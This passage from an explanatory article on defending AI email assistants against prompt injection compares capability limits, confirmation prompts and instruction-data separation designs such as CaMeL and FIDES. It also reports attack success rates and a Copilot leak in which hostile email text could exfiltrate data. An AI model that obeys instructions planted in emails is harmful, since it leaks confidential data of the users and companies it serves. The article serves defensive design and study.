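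**Limiting combinations** means allowing each capability on its own but not all three in one session. For example, a host could switch off sending once the assistant has read outside email. Ordinary software can enforce this without judging whether an email is hostile, but the rule would block the clerk's legitimate replies far more often than attacks. This approach suits work that can be split into separate sessions, such as web research in one and confidential files in another.

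**Confirmation requests** let a person refuse an action prompted by hostile text, but people approve many requests that attackers have planted. Confirmation also helps only if the leak requires an action that triggers a request. With ReLeak, the data could leave while Copilot was answering a question, so the user would have had no outgoing message to refuse.

**Separating instructions from data** goes furthest. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It would handle the Harlow request roughly like this:

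1. One model sees the clerk's request but no emails. It writes a short program: find the unpaid invoice, extract its number, draft a reply and send it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program step by step.
3. When a step involves reading an email, a second model extracts the invoice number. This model has no tools, so hostile text can't make it send anything.
4. The software records where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the reply, it checks the recipient and the contents against a security policy.

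If an email contains an instruction to forward Harlow's contract, the contract isn't forwarded, because the program has no step that forwards a contract and the second model can't add one. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack.

In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with this protection, while an agent without it completed 84%. FIDES, a related design Microsoft researchers published the same year, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and blocks tool calls that would break a policy.

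Such designs work poorly when the next step depends on an email's contents. If the clerk writes "do whatever Harlow needs", the first model can't write the program without reading Harlow's email. Hostile text can still supply false information. The second model might extract a criminal's account number from a fake invoice, and the program would use it unless a policy required the number to match the supplier record. Someone has to write those policies, and if they are too strict, the clerk will again get many confirmation requests.

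### Can better models solve the problem?

Models have quickly become better at resisting hidden instructions. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within ten attempts 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 0.7% against Fable 5.1, less than a year later. The attacks changed in between, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is large. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and was more excited about this than about its scores for ability. The Decoder's article on Opus 5 suggested that Anthropic may have solved prompt injection for browsers, because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.

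Those scenarios tested Anthropic's own software with its safeguards in place, so the result reflects the safeguards as well as the model. According to Anthropic's September document, attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7 still succeed against newer models when those models have no additional safeguards. Even if the 129 scenarios are typical of real attacks, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

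People who favor relying on system design think a model can't be the final barrier while it reads instructions and data in one stream. Willison's three conditions reflect this view, since they are based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed and concern what the attacker could then take. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Cato's researchers likewise trace the Copilot flaws to the assistant's inability to reliably separate untrusted content from legitimate instructions.

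Much of the disagreement is about what would count as solving the problem. Companies already accept that some employees will fall for fraudulent emails, so they might accept an assistant that falls for them less often than an employee would. The comparison is fair for a single email, but a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next, whereas thousands of companies may use the same model with the same weakness. An assistant also reads messages that an employee would have deleted unopened.

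Protections built into a system's design can also fail, as the block in Copilot's code environment did. Engineers could fix that flaw and test that it stayed fixed, but a model's remaining weaknesses are harder to list because any wording might reveal a new one.

A company should rely less on the model to resist attacks when a leak would do more harm. At Fable 5.1's attack success rates, a company might reasonably let an assistant read outside email and send replies from a mailbox that contains only routine orders. In the finance director's mailbox, a single successful attack could expose salaries or a planned takeover, so it is safer for the assistant to save replies as drafts, which adds only a few clicks to the director's day.
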